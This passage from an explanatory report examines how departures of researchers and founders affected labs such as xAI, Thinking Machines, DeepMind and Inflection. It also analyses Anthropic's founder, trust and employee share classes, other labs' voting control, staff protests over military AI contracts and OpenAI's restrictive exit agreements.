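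The Next Web plausibly concludes that xAI's problems were organisational, because the company had plenty of money and computers. But the co-founders didn't all leave for the same reason. Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands for better models. Greg Yang stepped down after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Wu thanked Musk for his support in a farewell message, The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reports. Money may also have made leaving easier, since co-founders with a fortune in vested shares have less need of another grant.

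It is hard to tell whether anyone followed the co-founders out. The Information's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* counts more than 50 other researchers and engineers who left after the merger, some for Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, but that number includes people whom xAI laid off or fired. In November 2026, Musk's AI group laid off about 60 more people, most of its team for generating video and images, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Musk evidently isn't relying on his staff's loyalty to keep his job, since he has removed so many of them himself.

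xAI seems to have suffered. In March Musk said it was "not built right", and he later told the staff of Cursor, a coding start-up that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that his AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, as The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports. The departures may have caused some of this, but researchers may also have left because the products were already doing badly. SpaceX still had its data centres and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). That income limits the financial damage from losing researchers, but the rented capacity helps the lab's competitors.

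SpaceX's market debut is a poor measure of that damage. Bloomberg Government reports that the company raised $75 billion in June 2026, less than three months after the last of Musk's xAI co-founders left. But its satellite business earned more than the whole company's profit the year before, and the AI arm lost $1.2 billion, so investors could have bought the shares without valuing xAI highly. The $250 billion price for xAI in the merger is also a poor guide to its value, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

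### Thinking Machines Lab

After leaving OpenAI, Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in late 2024, and several former colleagues joined her. They included Barret Zoph, who had run the daily work of OpenAI's post-training team (which turns a newly trained model into a usable product), and the researchers Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. A group of staff loyal to Murati seemed to be forming.

Meta tried to buy Thinking Machines in 2025. When that failed, it recruited Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's co-founders. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports an offer of up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous". Thinking Machines could refuse a sale, but it couldn't stop Meta from hiring its founders one at a time.

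In January 2026, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that he had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI didn't share her concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two more researchers were leaving by the end of that week, one of them for OpenAI.

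Murati, who reportedly has the deciding vote on the board, stayed in charge. She appointed Soumith Chintala as chief technology officer the day Zoph left, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). The company kept recruiting, including from Meta, and had about 140 staff by spring, according to TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*. In July it released Inkling, its first model, which anyone can download and adapt. The lab admits that Inkling isn't the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026).

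Investors are still interested in Thinking Machines Lab. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, up from $12 billion in July 2025. A third of the team had left by November 2026, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026), a Russian report on the same fundraising.

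The departures may have lowered the company's asking price. Kahn and Goldman mention earlier talks at $50 billion, before Zoph and the others left. If both figures are accurate, the asking price fell by a fifth while the company was getting closer to having a model to sell. But prices discussed in talks are imprecise, and investors' enthusiasm for AI companies changed over the same months. The safest conclusion is that a start-up can lose several founders within a few months and still attract money, at least when its chief executive stays.

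### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in mid-2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company. Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, had founded it in 2024 with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

No researchers are publicly known to have followed Gross. He was chief executive, but Sutskever had the scientific reputation that drew researchers and much of the money, so the lab still had the person it needed most. The board would have been in a very different position if Sutskever had left and Gross had stayed.

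Outsiders know little about how much the exit harmed the company. It still hadn't released a model by January 2026, which would be a warning sign at most companies, but Sutskever had said from early on that it might wait for a breakthrough in safety before releasing anything.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google DeepMind lost well-known researchers in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined Anthropic shortly afterwards.

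On 5 August Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior figures at Google, went with him. By early December the company had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

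On the same day, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and doesn't have the title of chief executive himself, according to Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

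Hassabis kept a senior post and told staff he wanted to spend more time on strategy and drug discovery, so this didn't test whether staff would defend a dismissed founder. His successor also came from inside the company. Hayes and colleagues found that inside appointments were associated with fewer departures among other managers than outside ones.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news, which took about $200 billion off the value of a $4 trillion company. Investors heard about Dean and Hassabis on the same day, when Google's next main model was already months late, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to either man. Google had released Gemini 4 by October, but much of the work on it must have come before the exits, so any effect on the quality of Google's research may not appear until later models.

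### What a parent company changes

Threats to quit give staff less power when a parent company owns the lab. Alphabet decides who runs DeepMind, and it can move people in from other parts of Google. It also owns the computers and has income from search and advertising, so it can wait for new recruits to learn the work. Waiting is harder for an independent lab that needs to raise money within a few months.

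DeepMind's staff also have less reason to panic when colleagues leave. In the earlier example of a company with 100 staff, each person had an outside offer worth $1.2m and held $2m in shares that became worthless if too many others left. If those shares were instead in a large parent company, and the lab accounted for a tenth of the parent's value, they would still be worth $1.8m after the lab collapsed. An employee who cared only about money would stay, whatever the others did. By the same reasoning, DeepMind's staff have less financial reason than OpenAI's did to demand a leader back.

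Alphabet could also afford to help the people who left. It is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply the company with computing power, so it has a share in whatever Dean's group achieves. This may be good business, but it also makes leaving more attractive to the next group, and Alphabet may find it harder to refuse them similarly friendly terms.

A parent company can be the reason people leave. Nolan cites Financial Times reports that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review of research papers, delaying some by six months, and had moved most of the main AlphaFold paper's authors to other projects. Google understandably wants to protect and sell its models, but researchers who joined to publish open-ended science had lost part of what attracted them. Neither Hassabis nor anyone else at DeepMind had the votes to overrule Alphabet.

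### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Usually, the large company agrees on jobs with the leaders and on a licence with the start-up's board, then pays the start-up, which passes much of the money on to its investors. The leaders resign, most of the team accepts job offers from the large company, and the start-up continues with its remaining staff and assets.

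In the best-known deal of its kind, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff of about 70 in March 2024. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit. It kept its name, its technology and its chatbot, Pi, appointed a new chief executive, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

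Inflection's directors could still refuse the licence, bargain over its price, choose the next chief executive and decide what the remaining company would do, but they couldn't make the team stay. Suppose a start-up is worth $1 billion with its team and $100 million without it, and a buyer offers $500 million for a licence. If the directors refuse and the team leaves anyway, shareholders have $100 million. If they accept, shareholders have up to $600 million. Accepting is better for shareholders, even though they end up with much less than the original $1 billion.

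The buyer could hire the team and pay the start-up nothing. It pays for a licence because it wants to use the existing models and code, and because a lawsuit over trade secrets could cost more. Both reasons give the start-up's board some bargaining power. Reid Hoffman, Inflection's third co-founder, sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft, which may have made their negotiations easier.

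In a similar case in March 2026, Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people create their own AI agents, as Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports. The team joined Meta's superintelligence group, and Dreamer's backers were to get their money back. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so it isn't clear how much Meta paid for technology and how much for people, or what powers Dreamer's board kept. But the company had launched only that year, and its board must have had little to run once the founders and team left.

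These deals show that a whole team can change employers within weeks. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff, made four months before the Inflection deal, was therefore more plausible than it may have looked. But Inflection's team was about a tenth the size of OpenAI's, and its board agreed to the move and got paid for it. Moving 770 people against their board's wishes would have raised harder questions about licences, trade secrets and the cost of replacing everyone's shares.

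Buying a team does not guarantee that it will stay. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI that brought back Shazeer and some of his colleagues. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later.

| Lab | Who left | Who is known to have gone too | Formal control | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | All 11 of Musk's co-founders | More than 50 others left, not all by choice | Musk throughout | Musk said the lab had fallen behind |
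| Thinking Machines Lab | Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and others | Metz and Schoenholz moved with Zoph | Murati throughout | First model released, talks at a $40 billion valuation |
| Safe Superintelligence | Gross, the chief executive | No researchers publicly known | The company's board | Sutskever became chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Shazeer, Jumper, Dean | Two colleagues followed Jumper, three left with Dean | Alphabet throughout | Kavukcuoglu took over daily control |
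| Inflection | Suleyman and Simonyan | Most of the staff | Inflection's board | New chief executive, sales to businesses |
| Dreamer | The founders | The team | Dreamer's board | Backers to be repaid |

### What people follow when they leave

Thinking Machines is the clearest case of people following a leader, and it also shows how soon they can leave. Several people who had worked with Murati at OpenAI joined her new company, which suggests that they trusted her. They also got a founder's or early employee's share of a start-up that investors soon valued at $12 billion. Some of them left after little more than a year, when other labs offered more, or something different. A leader can't assume that former colleagues who join her promising new venture would also give up a good job to save her position.

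Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz seem to have moved to OpenAI as a group. Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph there, so the three could keep working together. Jaravel and colleagues' finding that inventors lose output when they lose a regular collaborator would be one reason to move this way. The group split up in August 2026, when Zoph joined Google as a vice-president of research, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), and Metz went to Meta, as The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* reports. If Metz had gone to OpenAI mainly to stay with Zoph, he evidently valued something else more within seven months.

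Money was probably a large factor in the January moves. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". Shares in a young lab might one day be worth a fortune, but recruits to Meta or Google can sell their shares within months. The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, and Kahn and Goldman suggest that scarce computing power may have mattered. But someone who expects a $12 billion start-up to grow several times over may prefer its shares to a large salary at Meta.

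The AlphaFold group is the hardest to interpret. Adler and Pritzel joined Anthropic soon after Jumper, perhaps out of loyalty to him as a scientific leader. But Google had already broken up much of the AlphaFold team, so all three may have been looking for a better place to do their research. About a quarter of people leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic. At that rate, about three of the 13 departed AlphaFold authors would have gone there, which is how many did. Their choice of Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that anyone followed Jumper. The timing is better evidence, because independent decisions would be less likely to fall within a few weeks of one another.

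Dean's group may have been following a research programme as well as Dean himself. He told the New York Times that a privately held company could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. Ghemawat had worked closely with Dean for decades, so it is almost impossible to tell how much he was drawn by the programme and how much by his colleague. The 43 people hired since then would be better evidence, but only if someone found out how many had worked for Dean before and what other options they had.

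These cases also make group departures look more common than they are. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) found press reports of only 50 moves, by 48 researchers, between seven leading labs from January 2025 to August 2026. The Information counted more than 50 departures from xAI alone over a much shorter period. Journalists write about Nobel laureates, founders and groups, but seldom about a research manager who leaves without their team.

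Selective reporting could greatly distort the public evidence. Suppose 100 senior researchers leave their labs and only ten take colleagues with them. If journalists report eight of those ten cases but only nine of the other 90, readers will see 17 departures, nearly half of them with followers, when the true share is one in ten. David Silver's exit may resemble the unreported cases. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left early in 2026 to found a company in London. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked directly with him on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, had already left in 2024 to start a different company with someone else.

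## Control written into charters and prospectuses

Musk had enough votes to keep control of xAI even without loyal staff. Other leaders have less protection, and their position depends on company charters and on agreements that outsiders often can't see. Anthropic probably has the most elaborate arrangement of any frontier lab.

### Anthropic's founders and their single share

Anthropic's seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They left OpenAI over its direction on safety, according to the investment site inter.capital. Their departure didn't change who controlled OpenAI, but they started their own company.

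That company went public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total. The buyers received Class A shares, one of five classes that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
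| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on matters put to shareholders generally | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

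Class F is a single share with a fixed percentage of the general vote. Lichtenberg explains that Class A holders together can never have more than 49.9% of that vote, however many new shares the company issues. The company warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders own a much smaller share of the company than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder would then own about 1.4%, and all seven together about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% between them.

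Ordinary shares with extra votes wouldn't protect founders who gave away that much. If founders own a fraction $s$ of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders' part of the vote is

$$v = \frac{10s}{1+9s}$$

The Class F share lets Anthropic's founders keep their pledges without losing control. They would have 53% of the votes if they owned 10% of the company, and 17% if they owned 2%. A co-founder could give away as much as 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

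The founders can also vote their Class A shares for as long as they hold them. They own at least about a tenth of the shares that make up the other 49.9% of the general vote, so if all seven voted the same way, they would have about 55%. Dario Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Donating shares therefore doesn't always mean giving up their votes.

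The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. The three founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, share a similar special class of stock. Anthropic's investors could have refused, but they had a reason to agree because they were about to own part of one of the most valuable companies in the world.

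### Four people, and later perhaps two

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the votes. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of three co-founders to direct those votes, and four co-founders could vote the share against him.

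If no majority can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the Class A votes favours a proposal. Its total support is then

$$0.501a + 0.499a = a$$

If the founders deadlock, the special share has no effect, and the decision falls to the other shareholders, including the investors the share was meant to keep out. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences before a vote.

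Fewer people are needed to direct the share as founders leave. Three are enough if five remain, and two are enough if three remain. Those two could be the Amodei siblings. The share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

This rule makes the founders' control depend on staying together. If xAI had had the same rule for Musk and his 11 co-founders, his special votes would have lapsed in late June 2026, about three months after the last two left. If only three founders remained under such a rule, each would have power over the others, since any of them could end the arrangement by leaving. This is also an exit threat, but one person can make it, and it puts pressure on the other founders rather than the board.

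### The trust's power over the board

Dario Amodei has less protection than these votes suggest, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the directors through its single Class T share. The founders' votes decide only the remaining seats.

Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous writer loops. The trust had the right to fill four of them. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. For the other three seats, the common shareholders had elected the Amodei siblings, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. Since the listing, Founder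 LLC has had the deciding vote on any seat that the trust doesn't fill.

With all seats filled, the trust's directors can dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three, even if the founders object. If one of the trust's seats is vacant, the same vote would split three to three. The charter that loops examined lets the chief executive break ties on the board except where he has a conflict of interest, but Amodei wouldn't need that second vote, because a tied motion fails anyway. He could be dismissed only if he stepped aside or another director changed sides. By leaving a seat empty, the trustees had therefore given up their ability to dismiss him with their own directors' votes alone.

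Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023, and only Neil "Buddy" Shah is still a trustee. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. A fifth seat was vacant at the time of the filing.

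Neither shareholders nor staff can vote out Anthropic's trustees, and the trustees have no shares that would lose value in a walkout, so they are harder to pressure than directors at most companies. But OpenAI's directors had no shares to protect in 2023 either, and they still gave way. Trustees who care about how AI develops would have to consider where several thousand Anthropic employees might go and who would be in charge of them there.

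The trustees also depend on other people for almost all their information. The trust's powers don't extend to daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's account of the filing. Under the earlier charter, the company had to notify the trust before a few major decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors, but they wouldn't learn from it whether the chief executive was being honest with the board, which was the question at OpenAI.

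### What employees can vote on

The Class E shares give Anthropic's employees a formal say, which is rare, but its scope is narrow. The prospectus cover restricts Class E to "certain limited matters" without listing them, and Popular AI describes them as specified protections. Employees can't use these shares to vote on ordinary shareholder business or to elect directors, since the trust and Founder LLC can fill every seat between them. An employee who also owns Class A shares can vote those like any other investor.

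Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the staff vote could be very important if the founders and the trust disagree. After reading the October version of the prospectus, he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company through Class F and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the cover neither confirms it nor rules it out. The cover gives the trust authority "generally" to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions, and an override of the trust could be one of the limited matters on which employees vote. But Mowshowitz's one-line summary doesn't specify the majorities needed, or whether overruling the trust means removing its directors, replacing the trustees or cancelling the Class T share.

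If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed who can defeat the trust. Under the charter in force in early October, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. In Mowshowitz's account, the founders and employees have that power instead.

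Even if the provision letting investors remove the trust had survived, they would need the founders' support to use it. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general vote, so it can block anything that requires a majority or supermajority of all votes. The founders would need support from only some investors to remove the trust.

### Who would have to agree

If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders wanted him back, those founders could try to persuade the trustees, who can remove the directors they elected. The trustees are few in number and have no financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's staff had no such body to appeal to in 2023, because no one had authority over the directors.

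The founders could also threaten to resign and take staff with them. All seven have worked together since before Anthropic existed, and one, Kaplan, is its chief science officer. A group this committed could make staying look risky to everyone else. They would still need an employer with enough computers, and the obvious candidates are Amazon and Google. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. But either company could offer to hire the staff without a board seat, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff.

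The third possibility depends on Mowshowitz's reading. At least four founders would have to agree to use the Class F share against the trust, and the employees would have to vote with them.

Voting is easier for employees than walking out. They don't have to give up unvested shares or find a new job, and if the ballot is secret, they don't have to explain their choice to colleagues. Suppose 40% of employees are loyal to the chief executive and the rest have no strong feelings about him. If the override needs a simple majority of staff, just over one in six of the others must support it. If it needs two-thirds, about 44% of them must. That many could easily vote for it out of fear that the company will fall apart, which is probably why many employees signed at OpenAI.

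The people who hire staff would also decide who can vote. Anthropic is growing so fast that most of its technical staff at the end of a year may have joined that year. Management could quickly change the electorate by hiring people who agree with it, without asking anyone about loyalty, and the trust has no part in recruitment. Of everything in the labs' documents, this arrangement comes closest to the idea that a chief executive gains power by choosing the staff.

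The same rule would restrain founders who had lost their employees' confidence, because the override would fail if most of the staff sided with the trust, however united the founders were. Directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, whereas a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange unless the charter allows shareholders to act in writing. The OpenAI crisis was over in five days, so resignations might decide a similar dispute at Anthropic long before shareholders could vote.

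### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Its stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Investors who wanted faster growth might push the company to take more risks, but under this structure they could not force it to.

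That is a reasonable argument against control by outside investors, but a less convincing one for control by these seven people, because it assumes that their judgement will stay good and that the prospect of enormous wealth won't affect it. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Even after giving away 80%, each would have about $4 billion that depended on the company's success. The trustees exist partly to correct for this, so it matters a great deal whether the founders can overrule them.

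Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects to giving power to people who don't answer to anyone with money at stake. His example, in Fortune, was Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that Unilever bought but that has an independent board to protect its social mission. When that board took a political stand, several American states sold nearly $1 billion of holdings in Unilever. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and said the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to Unilever, and couldn't easily be removed.

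Fried's comparison fits Anthropic's trust, since trustees who lose the owners a fortune can still re-elect one another. Mowshowitz worries about nearly the opposite, that the founders could override the trust if their staff supported them. If founders and employees can do that, Fried has less reason to fear that nobody can remove the trustees, though public shareholders still can't remove them on their own.

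Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have, yet none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on it. Trustees with experience of government and finance might be better than safety researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they would probably be worse at noticing when a chief executive had misdescribed a safety test.

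Loops was more concerned about secrecy than about the division of power. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that could limit whom the trust may appoint. Loops wanted Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might make it do so.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board that supervises her brother. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprint from Reuters, reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put her on the nominating committee. The trust can still choose its own directors, so her seat gives the founders influence over the board but not control.

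### Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He doesn't need the consent of a trust or a majority of co-founders. Meta's special shares carry ten votes each, so by the formula above, one person who held all of them would need only about 13% of the company to have 60% of the votes. If directors dismissed him, he could replace them and return.

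Meta's AI researchers therefore have no realistic way to protect or remove Zuckerberg through the board. They can leave, and he would have to spend money and time in response, but he decides how much.

Musk is even better protected at SpaceX, where he holds 85% of the votes. Any loyalty staff feel toward him helps him get people to work hard or accept a change of plan, but he does not need it to stay in charge.

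Zuckerberg's control also weakens if he sells or gives away enough of his ten-vote shares, while the Class F percentage doesn't depend on what Anthropic's founders do with their money. But Anthropic's founders can lose their votes because colleagues leave, and Zuckerberg can't.

### OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the commercial company. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The restructuring gave Altman no special votes, so a board that lost confidence in him could dismiss him, as the board did in 2023.

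Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so much the same people would make a decision and review it. Anthropic's trust is similar on paper, but its trustees are a separate group from Anthropic's directors. They could review a dismissal more independently, though they would know less about it.

Neither Altman nor Dario Amodei can choose most of the board that could dismiss him, so both have more to gain from staff support than Musk or Zuckerberg does. This is true of Amodei even though his founding group has a majority of the general vote.

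Murati seems to have taken no such risk at Thinking Machines Lab. Her vote on its board reportedly counts for one more than the votes of all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine. The company is private and hasn't published its charter, so this rests on press reports. If they are accurate, the founders who left in January 2026 could hurt the company by leaving but couldn't use their departure to get the board to overrule her. Investors could still refuse to provide more money, which may be the only effective check on a leader with this much control at a young company.

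### Warnings about named people

Companies that give a leader lasting control often warn investors that they also depend on that leader, as SpaceX does with Musk and Anthropic with Dario Amodei. Meta's annual report for 2023 gave unusual detail, warning that Zuckerberg and some other managers take part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational flying, and that Zuckerberg's absence could seriously harm the business.

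These warnings cover a different risk from the one the voting rules create. Shareholders in SpaceX or Meta face both: the company might suddenly lose its founder, and nobody could remove him if he led it badly. The second risk is smaller at Anthropic, because the trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive. But the first may be larger than a warning about one man implies, since the company could lose several founders at once if it dismissed him.

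According to Meta's filings, if Zuckerberg dies, his shares pass to people or entities he has chosen, who might inherit much of his control. Anthropic's founders can't pass on the Class F share this way, because the arrangement ends when too few of the original seven remain.

The trust would then have more power over Anthropic than any other party. KSL reports that the board would also be split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. This would slow a takeover, since a buyer would need at least two elections to win a majority. The staggered terms would matter less while the trust still chose most of the directors, because no number of ordinary shares would win those seats. If anyone else ever acquired the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. Anthropic says it wants to keep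 "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

These rules determine who votes after the founders are gone, but the directors would still have to find a chief executive the remaining staff were willing to work for.

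## What staff have said in public, and what limits it

Staff who would defend a chief executive against the board can also oppose that chief executive. Employees at Google, OpenAI and other AI companies have done so in open letters since 2018, usually over a contract or policy rather than who should be in charge. They won an early dispute at Google but have had less success since. People who left OpenAI had strong financial reasons not to criticize the company.

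### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw because "Google should not be in the business of war", as Castelino reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

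The employees won without endangering the company. About a dozen people resigned, or one for every 330 signatures, though the signatories hadn't promised to quit. Google could easily have replaced those who left. Its managers also had little at stake, since they were giving up one contract and nobody was asking them to resign.

A Google spokesman said most people had signed the letter before the company could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. That may be true, and people can sign any letter that spreads quickly before they hear the company's side. But the protest continued after Google explained the project.

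### Military contracts in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In late February employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to hold to the same limits. The letter had more than 200 signatories on 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

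The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, with similar demands. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. All these employees were siding with a competitor's chief executive, so they can hardly have been acting out of loyalty to the person who hired them.

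OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned in protest. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff may have helped bring this about, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT at the time.

Google's staff had less success in opposing military work. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter to Pichai. Google went ahead with a deal allowing use for "any lawful purpose" and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said the letter eventually gathered about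 1,000 signatures.

Staff now find it harder to organise than they did in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' position. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, because its competitors had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused. Google might have rejected the staff's demand even if 4,000 people had signed again.

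### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who have left a company can usually criticise it more freely than those who still work there. At OpenAI this wasn't so until May 2024, when Piper revealed the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Leavers had to promise never to criticise the company, for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Leaked documents later showed how OpenAI put pressure on people to sign:

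1. A separation letter told leavers to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested shares. Companies very rarely try to take back vested shares. At least two people received papers that expired after seven days.
2. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI told him instead that he couldn't take part in future tender offers. Until a private company lists its shares, a tender offer may be the only practical way to sell them.
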